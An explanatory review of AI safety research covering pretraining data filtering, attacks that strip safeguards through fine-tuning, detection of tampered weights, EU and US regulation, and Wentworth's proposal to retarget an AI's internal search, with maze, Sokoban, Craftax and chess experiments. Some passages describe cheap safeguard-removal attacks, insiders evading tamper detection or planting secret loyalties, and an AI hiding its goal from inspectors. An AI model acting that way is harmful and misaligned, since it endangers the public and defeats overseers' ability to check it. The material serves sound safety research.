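In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some with and some without biology text that could help someone make a weapon. Their software first searched every document for specialist terms. It kept about 91% of documents and sent the rest to a small topic classifier. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

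The effect was hard to measure because models can guess the answers to many test questions. On the usual biosecurity test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance level on that version and lost no measurable ability in other subjects.

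The researchers then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of specialist biology text, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the other defences.

The attack's ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the cost at about $200. For a model of this size, an attacker's main difficulty would therefore probably be finding good training text rather than paying for the computation.

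A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking, another defence, made it harder for models to use such passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

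O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is a fair point about a single abstract, but it is less reassuring about an agent with a web browser that can collect and combine hundreds of papers. For closed models, this weakness could be useful, because a developer could leave the knowledge out of the weights and give only vetted researchers access to a database containing it.

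### Finer filters and active suppression

Removing whole documents from training data wastes harmless text and misses dangerous fragments. A travel article might contain one paragraph on malaria drugs. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models had at most 1.8 billion weights, too few to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers used knowledge of medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while preserving knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

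The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of filter became more effective as models grew. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, which eases the worry that a model must know a subject to recognise what it should refuse.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used the removed documents to make the model worse at medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that increased the model's prediction error on medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need to train the model on for it to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

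| Defence | Model with 113 million weights | Model with 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million tokens | 0.15 million tokens |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens |

Compared with document filtering alone, suppression multiplied the attacker's work by 20 in the larger model and by 3 in the smaller one. A defence that grows stronger with scale would be valuable, because most of the evidence in this field comes from small models. But 2.09 million tokens, or about 16 novels' worth of text, is only about 0.01% of the larger model's pretraining data. On medical exam questions, a longer attack also erased the suppressed model's advantage over token filtering.

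These figures look far worse than those in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering withstood further training on hundreds of millions of tokens, but the two studies measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* tested answers to factual questions, whereas these figures measure how well a model predicts medical papers. A model may quickly learn to predict the papers' style and vocabulary without learning many of the facts in them. The models, subjects and filters also differed, so neither study shows how much training it takes to undo data filtering in general.

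According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering training data seems to work better for removing broad domains of knowledge than narrower behaviours. A developer can leave out most text on dangerous viruses without harming the model's other uses. Hacking is harder to filter out because it depends on the same understanding of software that makes a model a good programmer, and Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws. Filtering limits what a model can do in pursuit of an objective, but it doesn't stop someone from giving the model a new one.

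### Protecting safety during fine-tuning

A developer that runs a fine-tuning service has more options because it controls the training. For example, it can restrict how a customer's data changes the weights. Hossain and colleagues point out that such defences are of little use for open-weight models, since no one can make anyone who has the weights apply them.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, offer a method of this kind, called GuardSpace. They run a set of harmful requests through the model and record the activations x that enter each layer. From these they work out which parts of the layer's weights matter most for its response to harmful requests, and freeze them. The remaining parts become an adapter BA, which the customer's data can train. The layer's output is then:

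(W′ + BAP)x

W′ contains the frozen weights, and P is a matrix that deletes the directions found in the harmful activations. Suppose a layer takes in three numbers and every harmful request in the sample produces activations of the form (x₁, 0, 0). P then sets the first number to zero. A harmful request with activations (4, 0, 0) reaches the adapter as (0, 0, 0), so training the adapter cannot change the layer's response to it. A harmless request with activations (1, 2, 5) reaches the adapter as (0, 2, 5), which still gives the adapter two nonzero inputs to use.

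Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on grade-school maths. The rate of harmful answers afterwards was 3.6%, compared with 14.4% for the best earlier method, and maths accuracy was slightly higher, at 28% versus 26%.

The guarantee covers only requests whose activations resemble the sample. Ponkshe and colleagues found that activations for harmful and harmless requests overlap heavily, so if P deletes only a few directions, some harmful requests will get through, but deleting many leaves the adapter less room to learn the customer's task.

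Published scores are also a poor guide to which method is best. Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that the developers of two well-known methods tested them with different harmful questions and different judges. Li and colleagues found that a defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another stage.

Restricting changes to the weights may also fail when a model needs to learn a lot. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, argue that these methods are often ineffective for teaching a model to reason, which takes longer training and larger weight changes. They instead restore refusals afterwards with a LoRA adapter trained on harmful requests and refusals. In three models with 7 to 14 billion weights, this made the models about as safe as retraining all the weights did, while reducing their reasoning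 ability much less. In the model where they compared ranks, rank 1 was enough.

Developers can therefore restore refusals about as easily as attackers can remove them. This helps a company that damages a model's safeguards by accident, as do the constitutional adapters described earlier. Restoring refusals doesn't help against an attacker, who can change the weights again afterwards.

### Detecting a modified model

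Sometimes it is enough to know that somebody has changed a model. The simplest check uses a hash, a short fingerprint (often 256 bits) that software calculates from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. A developer can record the hash when a model passes its safety tests and sign it with a secret key. Every server can then recompute the hash and compare it with the signed one before loading the model.

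This check would catch the engineer in the earlier example who merges an adapter into the weights after the safety tests. It would miss changes made before the tests or by someone who controls the signing key. It would also miss steering vectors and altered instructions, which don't change the weights, so a developer has to sign the surrounding software and instructions too.

A hash shows that a file has changed but not how. Someone with both versions can learn more by subtracting one set of weights from the other. For example, if part of a weight matrix changed from the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) to (2.3, 1.6) and (0.1, 3.2), the differences are (0.3, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.2). The first difference is three times the second, so the change has rank 1. Rank-1 changes can remove refusals, so an inspector could compare the direction of this one with the model's known refusal direction.

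In 2025 Minder and colleagues reported that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's activations. They gave the original and fine-tuned models the same unrelated text and calculated the average difference in their activations over the first few words. When they added this difference to the model's activations as a steering vector, the model wrote text that resembled its fine-tuning data. An AI investigator with access to these results was much better at working out what a model had been trained on than one that could only question the model.

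The traces may be a sign of excessive training on one subject, because mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed them. An insider who knew about the detection method could therefore try to evade it by mixing in such text. Searching for suspicious phrases will not find every hidden trigger either. Li and colleagues describe triggers that consist of a theme, a change of language or a list of numbers that matches no word.

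| Threat | Signed hashes | Comparison with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Employee changes a model after its safety tests | Reveal the change | Can suggest what it does |
| Insider controls training from the start | Do not help | May have no clean original to use |
| Stranger shares a poisoned adapter | Show only who published it | May reveal its subject but miss a trigger |
| Criminal modifies an open-weight model at home | Do not help | Nobody else has the modified file |

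Detection is therefore most useful to organisations checking the models they run themselves. A fraud victim sees only the model's messages and cannot inspect its weights.

### The European compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, such as documenting how they trained the model. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model also becomes a provider if it uses more than one third of the original model's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). The company then has a provider's duties for the modification.

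The usual estimate for training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings further duties. For a model at that level, the threshold for modifiers is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. By the formula, training an adapter on a model with 70 billion weights, using 10 million tokens, would take 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷, or about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The real figure would be a little lower because most of the weights stay fixed. Someone could repeat this run almost 800,000 times before reaching the threshold.

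Even the long attack by O'Brien and colleagues used only about 1/1,800 of the computation used to train their model. Removing a refusal direction requires no training.

The compute threshold makes sense for its main purpose, which is to spare a school or small company that adapts a chatbot from a model developer's paperwork while covering firms that invest enough to build something substantially new. Compute is a reasonable rough measure of how much ability a modifier could have added, but a very poor measure of how much existing ability they have released by removing safeguards.

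A threshold low enough to cover the adapter in the example would also cover a huge number of harmless projects, and would still miss edits that need no training. A rule could instead depend on how the model behaves, for example by placing duties on anyone who distributes a copy that has lost most of its refusals. But the people most likely to misuse a model have no reason to distribute their copy or report it.

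That leaves the original developer as the easiest party to regulate. The Act exempts providers of open-source models from some duties, but providers whose models pose systemic risk must still assess and reduce that risk. Regulators could expect them to test the model as an attacker would use it, with its refusals removed and with further training in dangerous subjects, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss.

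### US testing and hosting platforms

In the United States, a developer's responsibility for modified models may depend partly on ordinary liability law, which requires reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that developers could be liable if criminals can easily adapt their models to cause serious harm. It is unclear how a court would apply the standard of reasonable care when no known method reliably prevents tampering. A developer could at least show that it had measured how easily its safeguards could be removed and had filtered the most dangerous material from its training data.

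Federal testing began with voluntary agreements in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) access to major new models before release. A test at that stage can still affect whether and how a developer releases a model. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights, so it could warn defenders but not prevent anyone from obtaining the model. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because their developers cannot withdraw them if a later test gives bad results.

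Hosting platforms can act after a model is released, but only on the copies they host. Hugging Face removed one modified GLM-5.3 while others stayed up, which shows how hard it is to judge a model by its advertised purpose. If a platform relied only on descriptions, people could keep their models online by changing the wording. It could instead test uploaded models for refusals, but would then have to decide what to do about security researchers who need models that refuse less. Either way, removal mainly hinders people who cannot make a modified copy themselves.

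## Would an agent with a retargetable search be easier to align?

If a small change can give an AI a harmful goal, a similar change might give it a good one. Most alignment methods reward a model for good behaviour and rely on it to learn a suitable goal during training. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2022 that developers could instead find the part of an AI that makes plans and write the goal into it directly.

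### Wentworth's proposal

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth observes that people who design alignment schemes often describe something complicated, then add that it would work better with good interpretability tools, which reveal what a network's internal numbers represent. Wentworth argues that if the tools were good enough, developers could skip the complicated scheme.

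The proposal makes two assumptions. One is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different minds learning about the same world arrive at much the same concepts. A capable AI would then have its own concept of something worth aiming it at, such as what its user intends. The other is that training produces a general-purpose search, which takes in a goal and returns a plan. If both hold, developers would take three steps:

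1. Find the AI's internal concept for the target they want.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it works towards that concept.

A booking agent whose training customers all wanted the cheapest trip might learn to pursue low prices, and nobody would notice until a customer cared more about comfort. If the agent also has a concept of what a customer wants, retargeting would connect that concept to the planner in place of low prices and leave the agent's knowledge of airlines and hotels unchanged.

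The booking agent's fault is one of inner alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the intended target. Wentworth argues that retargeting would eliminate this problem because developers would set the target themselves. It would not solve outer alignment, which means choosing the right target. For example, an agent that pursues whatever its customer wants will help a customer who wants to travel on a forged passport.

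Wentworth did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Developers would probably also have to repeat the edit throughout training, starting when the search was only partly formed, to prevent a misaligned AI from emerging first. Wentworth presented the idea as a baseline that removes one hard part of the problem and leaves the others easy to see.

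### Why training might produce a general search

A search can rule out many plans at once without considering each one. Wentworth's companion post on general-purpose search gives the example of a trip to the supermarket. A busy person first looks for a free hour, then picks a shop near wherever they will be, then remembers that frozen food means going straight home. Each step rules out a huge number of plans. The example is a response to some readers who took "search" to mean generating complete plans and throwing away the bad ones, which is hopelessly slow for any large problem.

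Wentworth expects training to favour this kind of search because it is compact. A navigation program for 100 towns could store a separate route for each of the 9,900 combinations of start and destination, or one map and one procedure for finding routes. If a solution needs fewer weights, the remaining weights can take many values, so more of the network's possible settings contain that solution and training is more likely to find it.

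A search that accepts any goal can also call itself on subgoals. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can search for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from Sacramento to Seattle. A search with one fixed goal can't do this, so training on problems with many parts should favour retargetable search.

In the comments on the companion post, Ivan Vendrov doubted the argument from compactness. If training strongly favoured compact solutions, researchers should have been able to shrink a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but they could only roughly halve it before its performance dropped sharply. He also pointed out that the argument from self-calling applies to networks that can repeat a computation, whereas most language models pass each word through a fixed sequence of layers. The second point has weakened since 2022 because many models now write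 out long reasoning and read it back before answering, which lets them repeat a procedure as often as needed.

Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, gave a further reason to expect general search. Agents in the real world often face new situations, so they can't have memorised the right response. Wentworth agreed that this was important and missing from the post.

These arguments are about what training should tend to produce. The next section covers what researchers found when they looked for goals and planning inside small trained networks.

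### Search or rules of thumb?

In the comments on the original post, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, called the proposal an interesting baseline but doubted that the systems that matter would contain such a search. He thought the arguments for this very specific claim about how intelligence works were fairly weak. Search also takes a lot of computation. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so it has to rely mostly on heuristics, learned rules of thumb that suggest a few promising plans.

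If the model compares only ten plans, or even a million, the outcome depends mostly on how it generates them, so changing the rule for choosing among them might have little effect. For example, an assistant trained to please people might draft ten replies that are all flattering. If it were told to pick the most honest one, the user would still get a flattering reply.

Wentworth answered that a search can generate its own heuristics by relaxing the problem, which means ignoring some of its constraints. In a maze, for example, if the search ignores the walls, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, and the length of that line helps it choose which corridor to try first.

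Say that one corridor leads to a point P at (3, 4) and another leads to a point Q at (6, 8). If the exit is at (0, 0), the straight-line distances are:

from P: √(3² + 4²) = 5

from Q: √(6² + 8²) = 10

The search therefore tries P first. If somebody moves the exit to (9, 12), the distance from P becomes √(6² + 8²) = 10 and the distance from Q becomes √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the search tries Q first. It doesn't need a new heuristic for the new exit. The estimate can mislead, since the corridor from P may be a dead end, but the search can then go back and try Q.

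Wentworth argues more generally that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, looking for a free hour first is a good rule for a busy person whether they are planning a meeting, a holiday or a visit to the cinema. Physical laws, money and time limit almost every plan, so a heuristic based on one of them will serve many goals.

This answers the claim that search must be slow, but it doesn't show that trained models work this way. Mazes are an unusually easy case, because the straight-line rule needs only the coordinates of the exit. It is much less obvious which constraints an AI should ignore to quickly estimate whether a plan respects its user's intentions.

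Shah also preferred the more complicated schemes because they can get some use out of poor interpretability tools. In debate, for example, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Even if the tools could show only that certain parts of one AI's network were active, its opponent could still point out that the first AI was thinking about making a pathogen. Retargeting needs tools good enough to find both the search and the concept, and partial success at either may be useless.

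### Which search should developers redirect?

Shah then asked what kind of system Wentworth had in mind. In one design, the whole AI is a search with a single built-in goal. Such a search would not need general heuristics, so training would fill it with shortcuts that work only for that goal. In the other design, the rest of the AI uses the search as a tool to solve one small problem after another. Redirecting the search would then leave unchanged the part of the AI that chooses those problems.

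Wentworth had roughly the second design in mind, but with the search itself generating most of the small problems. The edit should change only the outermost call, which starts all the others. An agent organising a conference, for example, might search for a venue and, within that search, look for the cheapest train to each city. Changing the outermost goal to "do what the user intends" changes the purpose of the venue and train searches while leaving the agent able to compare fares. The same edit to the train search would only ruin the travel plans.

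Shah accepted that a trained network could plausibly have this structure and saw no very strong reason why retargeting it would fail. But Shah expected real systems to be tuned to their training tasks, with search playing a smaller part, and wasn't sure where the AI's concepts would be in such a design.

They also disagreed about whether anyone could easily retarget an adult human. Shah doubted it, even given full knowledge of the brain and the ability to edit it. Wentworth thought it would basically work, since people already take on almost arbitrary jobs and work out how to do them. But he thought the resulting person would pursue their one target so single-mindedly that they would be quite unlike a normal human.

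A commenter on *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly research update, argued that a mind's values are spread across its habits, principles and interests, with no single place where an editor could write an ultimate goal. The commenter thought an editor might be able to make someone work on a given maths problem for ten minutes, but that it would be far harder to make them work on it for much of 50 years alone on an island, because they would eventually ask themselves why they were bothering. The editor couldn't just delete that question, since solving a hard problem depends on being free to ask which questions are worth pursuing.

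Another commenter replied that people can imagine having quite different goals and plan for them nearly as well as for their own. This suggests the ability to plan is separate from the goals it serves, at least for short periods. The first commenter became somewhat more optimistic after thinking about it for a few hours, but still couldn't find an edit that would last.

Developers could build in a place to write the target, as the designers of goal-conditioned agents do, instead of looking for one. A commenter on the original proposal noted that retargeting would also work on an AI whose programmers had written the search themselves. However, existing goal-conditioned agents, such as Li and colleagues' humanoid, have no concept of what anyone intends. A large language model probably has that concept, but nobody has found where to write a target in one.

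### Would a redirected agent be any good?

An objection in the same comment thread is that a retargeted search may perform poorly. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, combines a search with heuristics developed only to judge whether a move is likely to win. If someone redirected it to end up with as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but the heuristics would steer it towards the wrong moves. Its endgame table, which lists the outcomes of positions with few pieces left, would be useless. Somebody would have to compute a new table and develop new heuristics, which might amount to training a second program.

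The commenter expected most AIs to be like Stockfish in this respect, because specialised methods can be enormously faster. Sorting ten cards by shuffling them until they are in order takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, whereas a good sorting method needs a few dozen comparisons. An AI redirected towards human values might similarly understand the goal but lack the shortcuts for achieving it, and would lose out to AIs that nobody had redirected.

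Wentworth largely accepted that specialised heuristics are faster for most tasks, but replied that AIs relying on them would not be general, and that general AIs would pose most of the danger. Another commenter thought that developers with tools this good could probably retarget all the AIs that mattered, and that those AIs would then pursue human values inefficiently but well enough. The objector still thought that even moderate competition would matter, because the difference in efficiency could be so large.

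The goal-conditioned agents described earlier give a rough idea of how much performance an agent loses by being general. They reached roughly 60% to 80% of the performance of agents trained for a single task, a real loss but far smaller than the gap between random search and an efficient algorithm. However, those agents had trained on a wide range of random goals. A model trained on one goal and then given another could do much worse.

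Even if retargeting made an agent too weak to be useful, knowing its target would help. One commenter suggested that developers could read the target, restart training with different settings if the target was wrong, and check again before letting the AI act in the world.

### Finding the right concept

Wentworth expected the first step to be more a matter of composing a description of the target in the AI's internal language than of looking up a ready-made concept. Some targets would be easier to express than others, and Wentworth guessed that "what the user intends" would be easier than "human values".

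The best case for shared concepts comes from physics. In the 2025 update, Wentworth describes a gas in a box, whose molecules collide so chaotically that slight uncertainty about their motion soon grows enormous. After that, only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box help predict what the gas will do. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to describe it with those three quantities. But a commenter objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work, in which case an AI with a different kind of mind would have no strong reason to form them.

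An AI that has the right concept may still store it in a form people can't easily pick out. *The Plan* (2023), an earlier version of the update, discusses small low-rank edits like those that remove refusals, and predicts that they would be too unreliable for this purpose. The components these edits change usually respond to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks this happens because researchers choose a unit that is easy to measure, such as a direction in the activations, and assume the network uses it too.

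The concept also has to remain usable as the agent learns more. Early astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth. If an agent with their concepts and the goal of protecting every planet learned how the solar system works, it would have to decide whether to keep protecting the Moon and whether to start protecting the Earth. Its original concept doesn't settle either question. This is known as the pointer resolution problem. An AI's idea of what its user intends may be only as detailed as its training required, and could be extended in several ways as the AI learns more. Wentworth acknowledges in his original post that the AI would need to handle such shifts well, or the target might break down.

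The concept doesn't have to be perfect, though. Let U(x) be the true value of a plan x and V(x) the value according to the goal that developers wrote into the AI, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. If the AI chooses the plan x with the highest V, and y is the plan that is really best, then:

U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε

If plans are valued on a 100-point scale with errors of at most 1 point, the chosen plan is at most 2 points worse than the best one. Wentworth uses this result to argue that the danger comes from targets that are roughly right in ordinary cases and badly wrong in unusual ones. The standard illustration is a Soviet factory that managers judged by the number of nails it made, so it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The nail count was a reasonable measure until somebody tried hard to maximise it, and a powerful search would optimise its target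 much more strongly than a factory could.

### Hidden goals and missing theory

An AI that already had a different goal might try to prevent the edit. If it understood that developers were looking for its goal, it would have a reason to hide it, for example by making a harmless concept look like the one that drives its plans. Developers could reduce this risk by inspecting the network from the start of training, before it was capable enough to mislead them. This fits Wentworth's suggestion of retargeting throughout training, but it would take a lot of resources, and the tools would have to work on a search that has barely formed.

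Wentworth argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model according to people's ratings of its answers, encourages the model to hide its faults, because raters mark down only the faults they notice. Developers would also need to know that they had found all the planning that matters. Further training might create a second planner that bypasses a retargeted one, much as fine-tuning seems to bypass frozen safety weights.

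At the end of 2025, retargeting was still the last step of Wentworth's main plan for alignment, though the update describes it as the middle of a range of possible plans. The main obstacle was still understanding natural abstraction. Wentworth's research had produced a partial mathematical account of it, based on information that appears in many parts of a system at once, as a gas's temperature does. The account explains much less about how a network represents that information, a problem Wentworth described as wide open. Some commenters thought even this progress rested on too few simple examples. Developers therefore can't yet carry out the first step reliably.

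### Who gets to set the target?

If the method worked, it would work for anyone who could use it. The edit that connects an agent's planner to "what the user intends" could as easily connect it to "what makes this company richer" or "what keeps this president in power", because an agent smart enough to understand the good targets would also have concepts for these.

*The AI Alignment Paradox* (West and Aydin, 2024) makes a broader version of this argument. To behave well, a model must accurately distinguish good from bad. The more cleanly training separates this distinction from the model's other knowledge, the easier it may be for an adversary to reverse it without changing the rest. In the simplest case, the adversary reverses a goal vector by putting a minus sign in front of it.

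The evidence from current language models is mixed. The refusal direction fits the argument, because it can switch a behaviour off or on, but the misalignment directions that Drake and Eberstadt compared had too little in common for good and bad to be opposite ends of a single direction. West and Aydin offer their paradox as a concern to investigate, not as a claim that every gain in alignment must make a model easier to corrupt. Wentworth's method would go further than any current training, though, because it depends on finding a single place that controls what the agent pursues.

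A known goal slot would remove an obstacle for insiders who want to install a secret loyalty, because an engineer could do it in one step. Engineers would also need regular access to the slot if they had to retarget the model throughout training.

The same tools would let inspectors read the slot and compare it with the target the developer announced. A developer could also require several people to approve every change. But someone who stole or downloaded the weights could set a new target without their approval.

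## Have trained networks been found to contain goals that can be changed?

Most direct tests use small networks that play games, because researchers can edit the network's activations or weights and watch what the agent does next. Such edits have changed where an agent goes, which route it takes and which word a language model is working toward. No agent in these tests took on an arbitrary new goal and pursued it over a long task as well as it had pursued its old one.

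### Moving the cheese in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network of 3.5 million weights that another team had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner split, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. The researchers could predict its choice 82% of the time from three distances, including the number of steps from the fork to the cheese.

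Partway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. Eleven of these channels had high values wherever the cheese was. The researchers replaced the values in these eleven channels with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but only 11% of the time when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carried the cheese's location.

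Mini and colleagues then raised one of 32,768 numbers, at a point in one channel that matched a chosen part of the maze. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. To measure how reliably this worked, they removed the cheese, targeted each open square in turn and calculated the typical probability of a correct move along the direct path. In 13-by-13 mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven.

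Those figures imply a much lower chance of following a whole path. If each step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.695, the agent would follow the path exactly 2.6% of the time (0.695¹⁰), though it might still arrive after a detour. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network probably had other ways of tracking the cheese.

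The edit may have changed where the agent detected cheese without changing its goal. An agent that walks to a spot where it wrongly detects cheese is still seeking cheese. When the researchers subtracted the activations that the cheese normally adds, the agent usually behaved as if there were no cheese. Adding them a second time did not make it seek cheese more strongly. The experiment also did not make the agent seek a new kind of thing, such as dead ends.

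### Changing the plan in Sokoban

Sokoban requires more planning than a maze. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets and cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network to play Sokoban without giving it a planning procedure or a model of the game. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the network's activations, then predicted for each square whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction.

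Together, these predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move.

To check that the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the agent's activations to mark the short route as unused and to direct the agent along the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random edits of similar size succeeded at most 34% of the time. The plan therefore controlled the agent's behaviour, but the agent was still pushing boxes onto targets.

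Two more studies edited a similar network, with 1.29 million weights, while it played ordinary levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used probes to decide what to edit. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found single channels that held the same kind of information.

| What the edit was meant to change | How researchers located it | Success rate |
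|---|---|---|
| The agent's next move | Channels | 99.7% |
| The direction a box moves | Channels | 86.3% |
| The direction a box moves | Probe | 82.5% |
| Which box the agent moves next | Probe | 15.1% |
| Which target it fills next | Probe | 13.2% |

*An edit succeeded if the agent acted on at least one of the alternatives tried.*

The edit closest to changing a goal was changing which target the agent fills next, and it mostly failed. But the probe for the next target was the least accurate, so the researchers may not have found the right thing to edit.

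The two studies disagree about whether the network searches. The 2024 study tentatively concluded that the network does not compare several plans and pick the best, partly because the researchers could not find where it stored a plan's value. The 2025 study examined the weights and found a mechanism much like search. Some weights extend a route from one square to the next. Walls produce negative values that travel back along a blocked route and erase it. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

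The 2025 paper concludes that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Whether modern AI agents do the same is unresolved, according to the paper.

Even this well-understood planner is a poor test of retargeting. The blog post *Searching for Goals* calls retargeting infeasible in Sokoban. Every level has the same objective, so the network doesn't need to store that objective separately from its rules for tracing routes. Researchers can move a target to another square, but that only creates a new level with the same objective. The network may have no place where they could write a different goal, such as lining the boxes up along a wall.

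### Transplanting weights in Craftax

*Searching for Goals* describes a test inspired by Wentworth's proposal to retarget an AI's search. The researchers trained an agent with about 5 million weights on a billion steps of Craftax, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. The game has many possible objectives. The player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters, and earns a reward for each new achievement.

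The researchers first looked for goals in the agent's activations. Linear probes predicted the agent's likely goal well, but probes that saw only the game's raw observation did just as well. For example, if the agent is standing beside a tree and has no wood, it is easy to guess what it will do next. The probes therefore found no sign of a goal in the activations beyond what the situation already implied. Using the probes' directions as steering vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals.

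Editing the weights worked better. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the agent for 50 million steps on new rewards, such as one only for killing cows, while penalising large changes to the weights. They then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough for the original agent to match the fully fine-tuned copy on the new reward. At 32 bits per weight, 500 weights and their positions in the network fit in about 3.4 kilobytes.

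This is weaker evidence of successful retargeting than it sounds, because most of the new rewards were for things the normal game already rewarded the first time the agent did them. The other two were for actions that help it get around. The researchers also measured only the new reward, so their results don't show how well the agent kept its other skills.

They call the weight results "inconclusive". They think the agent has reflexes linked to particular goals, which the transplant strengthens or weakens, but no long-term planning that they could redirect. A reflex might make the agent attack any cow it sees. An agent that planned to find cows would also cross water to reach a distant herd, even if nothing nearby prompted it to.

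The researchers also found no common set of weights that they could edit to give the agent any goal. Different goals seemed to depend on different weights, so their method could strengthen a goal the agent had learned but offered no clear way to install an arbitrary one. They suggest this may matter less for language models, which have read so much text that they may already have learned something about any goal a developer would want to give them.

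### Looking ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a larger network, which has 109 million weights and suggests moves for Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. The program normally combines the network with a separate search, which the researchers switched off. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

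A probe could predict the player's second move, after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy. The researchers also replaced the activations on single squares with ones from a slightly altered board. Doing this on the square where the second move would land had an average effect large enough to cut a 50% chance of playing the correct first move to 13%. The equivalent figure was 37% for the most influential of the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the square that differed between the boards. The network was therefore using information about a future move to choose its present one.

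*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though this varies greatly between positions. Neither study changed what the network was trying to achieve, for instance by making it try to keep its pawns instead of winning.

Changing the target might not be enough to change behaviour. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found thousands of puzzles in which the network's middle layers ranked the winning move highest but its final layers replaced it with another, usually quieter one. Look-ahead still worked in these positions, and the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles when the researchers steered it to give less weight to the opponent's threats. If a similar preference overrides the results of a search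 in another AI, developers could give the search a new goal and see little change in behaviour.

### Planning in language models

Language models write one word at a time, but they sometimes prepare for a later one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues (2025). When the model was given a line of verse ending in "grab it", an internal feature for "rabbit" was active before it wrote the next line. Editing such features changed both the rhyming word and the words leading up to it.

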